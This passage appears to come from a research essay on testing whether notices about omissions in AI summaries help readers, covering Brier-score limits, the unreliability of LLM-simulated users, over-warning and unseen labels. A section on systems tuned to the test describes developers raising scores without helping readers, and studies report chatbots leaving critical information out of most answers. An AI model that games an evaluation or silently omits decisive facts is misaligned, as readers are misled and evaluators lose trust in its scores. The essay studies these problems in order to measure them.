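However, everyone sees the same notice. If a source changes the minds of 60% of readers, a shared notice can at best lead each of them to estimate a 60% chance that it will change theirs, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. Researchers should estimate this limit for each source, so that they don't blame a notice for disagreement among its readers. Giving readers a detailed role, with an age, a health problem and a decision to make, would reduce the disagreement.

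A changed decision isn't always a better one, since people can misread a trial report as easily as a summary. A panel of doctors could rate the decisions separately. Readers could also mark the passage that changed their minds, so researchers could check whether the summary had omitted it or only made it sound more certain.

People can disagree about whether a text discloses an omission. In *Remembered as Brief*, two AI judges agreed on this for 81% of chatbot answers, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. Researchers who ask readers what they believe don't have to decide what counts as a disclosure.

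### Simulated readers

Language models can stand in for human readers at a tiny fraction of the cost. Band and colleagues found that simulated and human readers gave closely matching results, but their readers mostly had to find an answer and a stated confidence in a paragraph. Noticing an omission is a different task, and a model may answer correctly without noticing it because it already knows the missing fact.

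*Remembered as Brief* shows how testing with a simulated user can mislead. The study had GPT-6 Luna play the user and make a plan from each chatbot answer. Between 20% and 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition, even one where two of the five chatbots left critical information out of 84% and 93% of their answers. The simulated user probably filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which a 70-year-old who has never read about sleeping pills couldn't do. The similar rates therefore don't show that omissions hardly matter to real users.

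Simulated people also behave too well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who were using AI agents, and found the simulators too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents never succeeded with simulated users on the hardest tasks but succeeded 31% of the time with real Americans. On a group of moderate tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with people, so simulations can underestimate or overestimate success. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with human participants and found widely different results, partly because people did only as much as they needed to, as readers of summaries surely do too.

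Researchers could use simulated readers to help find and remove confusing wording before a trial, but the evidence that a notice works has to come from people.

### Over-warning and unseen notices

A developer can flag every omission by putting a notice on every summary. If readers in the worked case saw a specific notice on all 100 summaries and said 70% each time, they would score 0.330, worse than with no signal. If all 100 summaries were faulty, the same answers would score an excellent 0.090. The test therefore reveals the problem only if it includes plenty of summaries that omit nothing decisive.

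A notice can also fail because readers don't see it. In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, about 20% of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. The researchers suggest that the label's small print may be one reason. A trial of notices should end with a similar question, but the main analysis should include people who missed the notice, because how often readers overlook a notice is part of how well it works.

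### Systems tuned to the test

Once developers know how a test works, they can improve their scores without helping readers, for example by learning what summaries of its sources tend to omit. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses the Brier score to rate the stated confidence of 15 models, keeps its 200 questions private. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing forecasting models on questions whose answers nobody knew when the models were trained. The equivalent for summaries would be to test models on sources published after their training.

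The choice of score also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained to forecast news events with five different proper scoring rules as rewards. In theory, all five reward honest probabilities equally, but the models forecast differently. If a developer has trained a summariser on the Brier score, evaluators should also measure AUROC, decisions and reading time, and should test with people who had no part in the training.

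### Languages and expertise

A notice that works in English may seem stronger or weaker in translation, as the IPCC's terms did to readers in different countries. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment in each language, with native speakers and sources written in that language.

Expertise affects a reader's estimate before any notice appears. A pharmacist who sees no mention of side effects may already say 60%, so a notice has less to add. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, because they wanted to measure the text alone. A test of disclosure should let readers use their knowledge, as they will in practice, and should report results for experts and beginners separately. For example, "Not covered: the 95% interval" might raise a statistician's estimate from 20% to 70% and leave the 70-year-old's unchanged.
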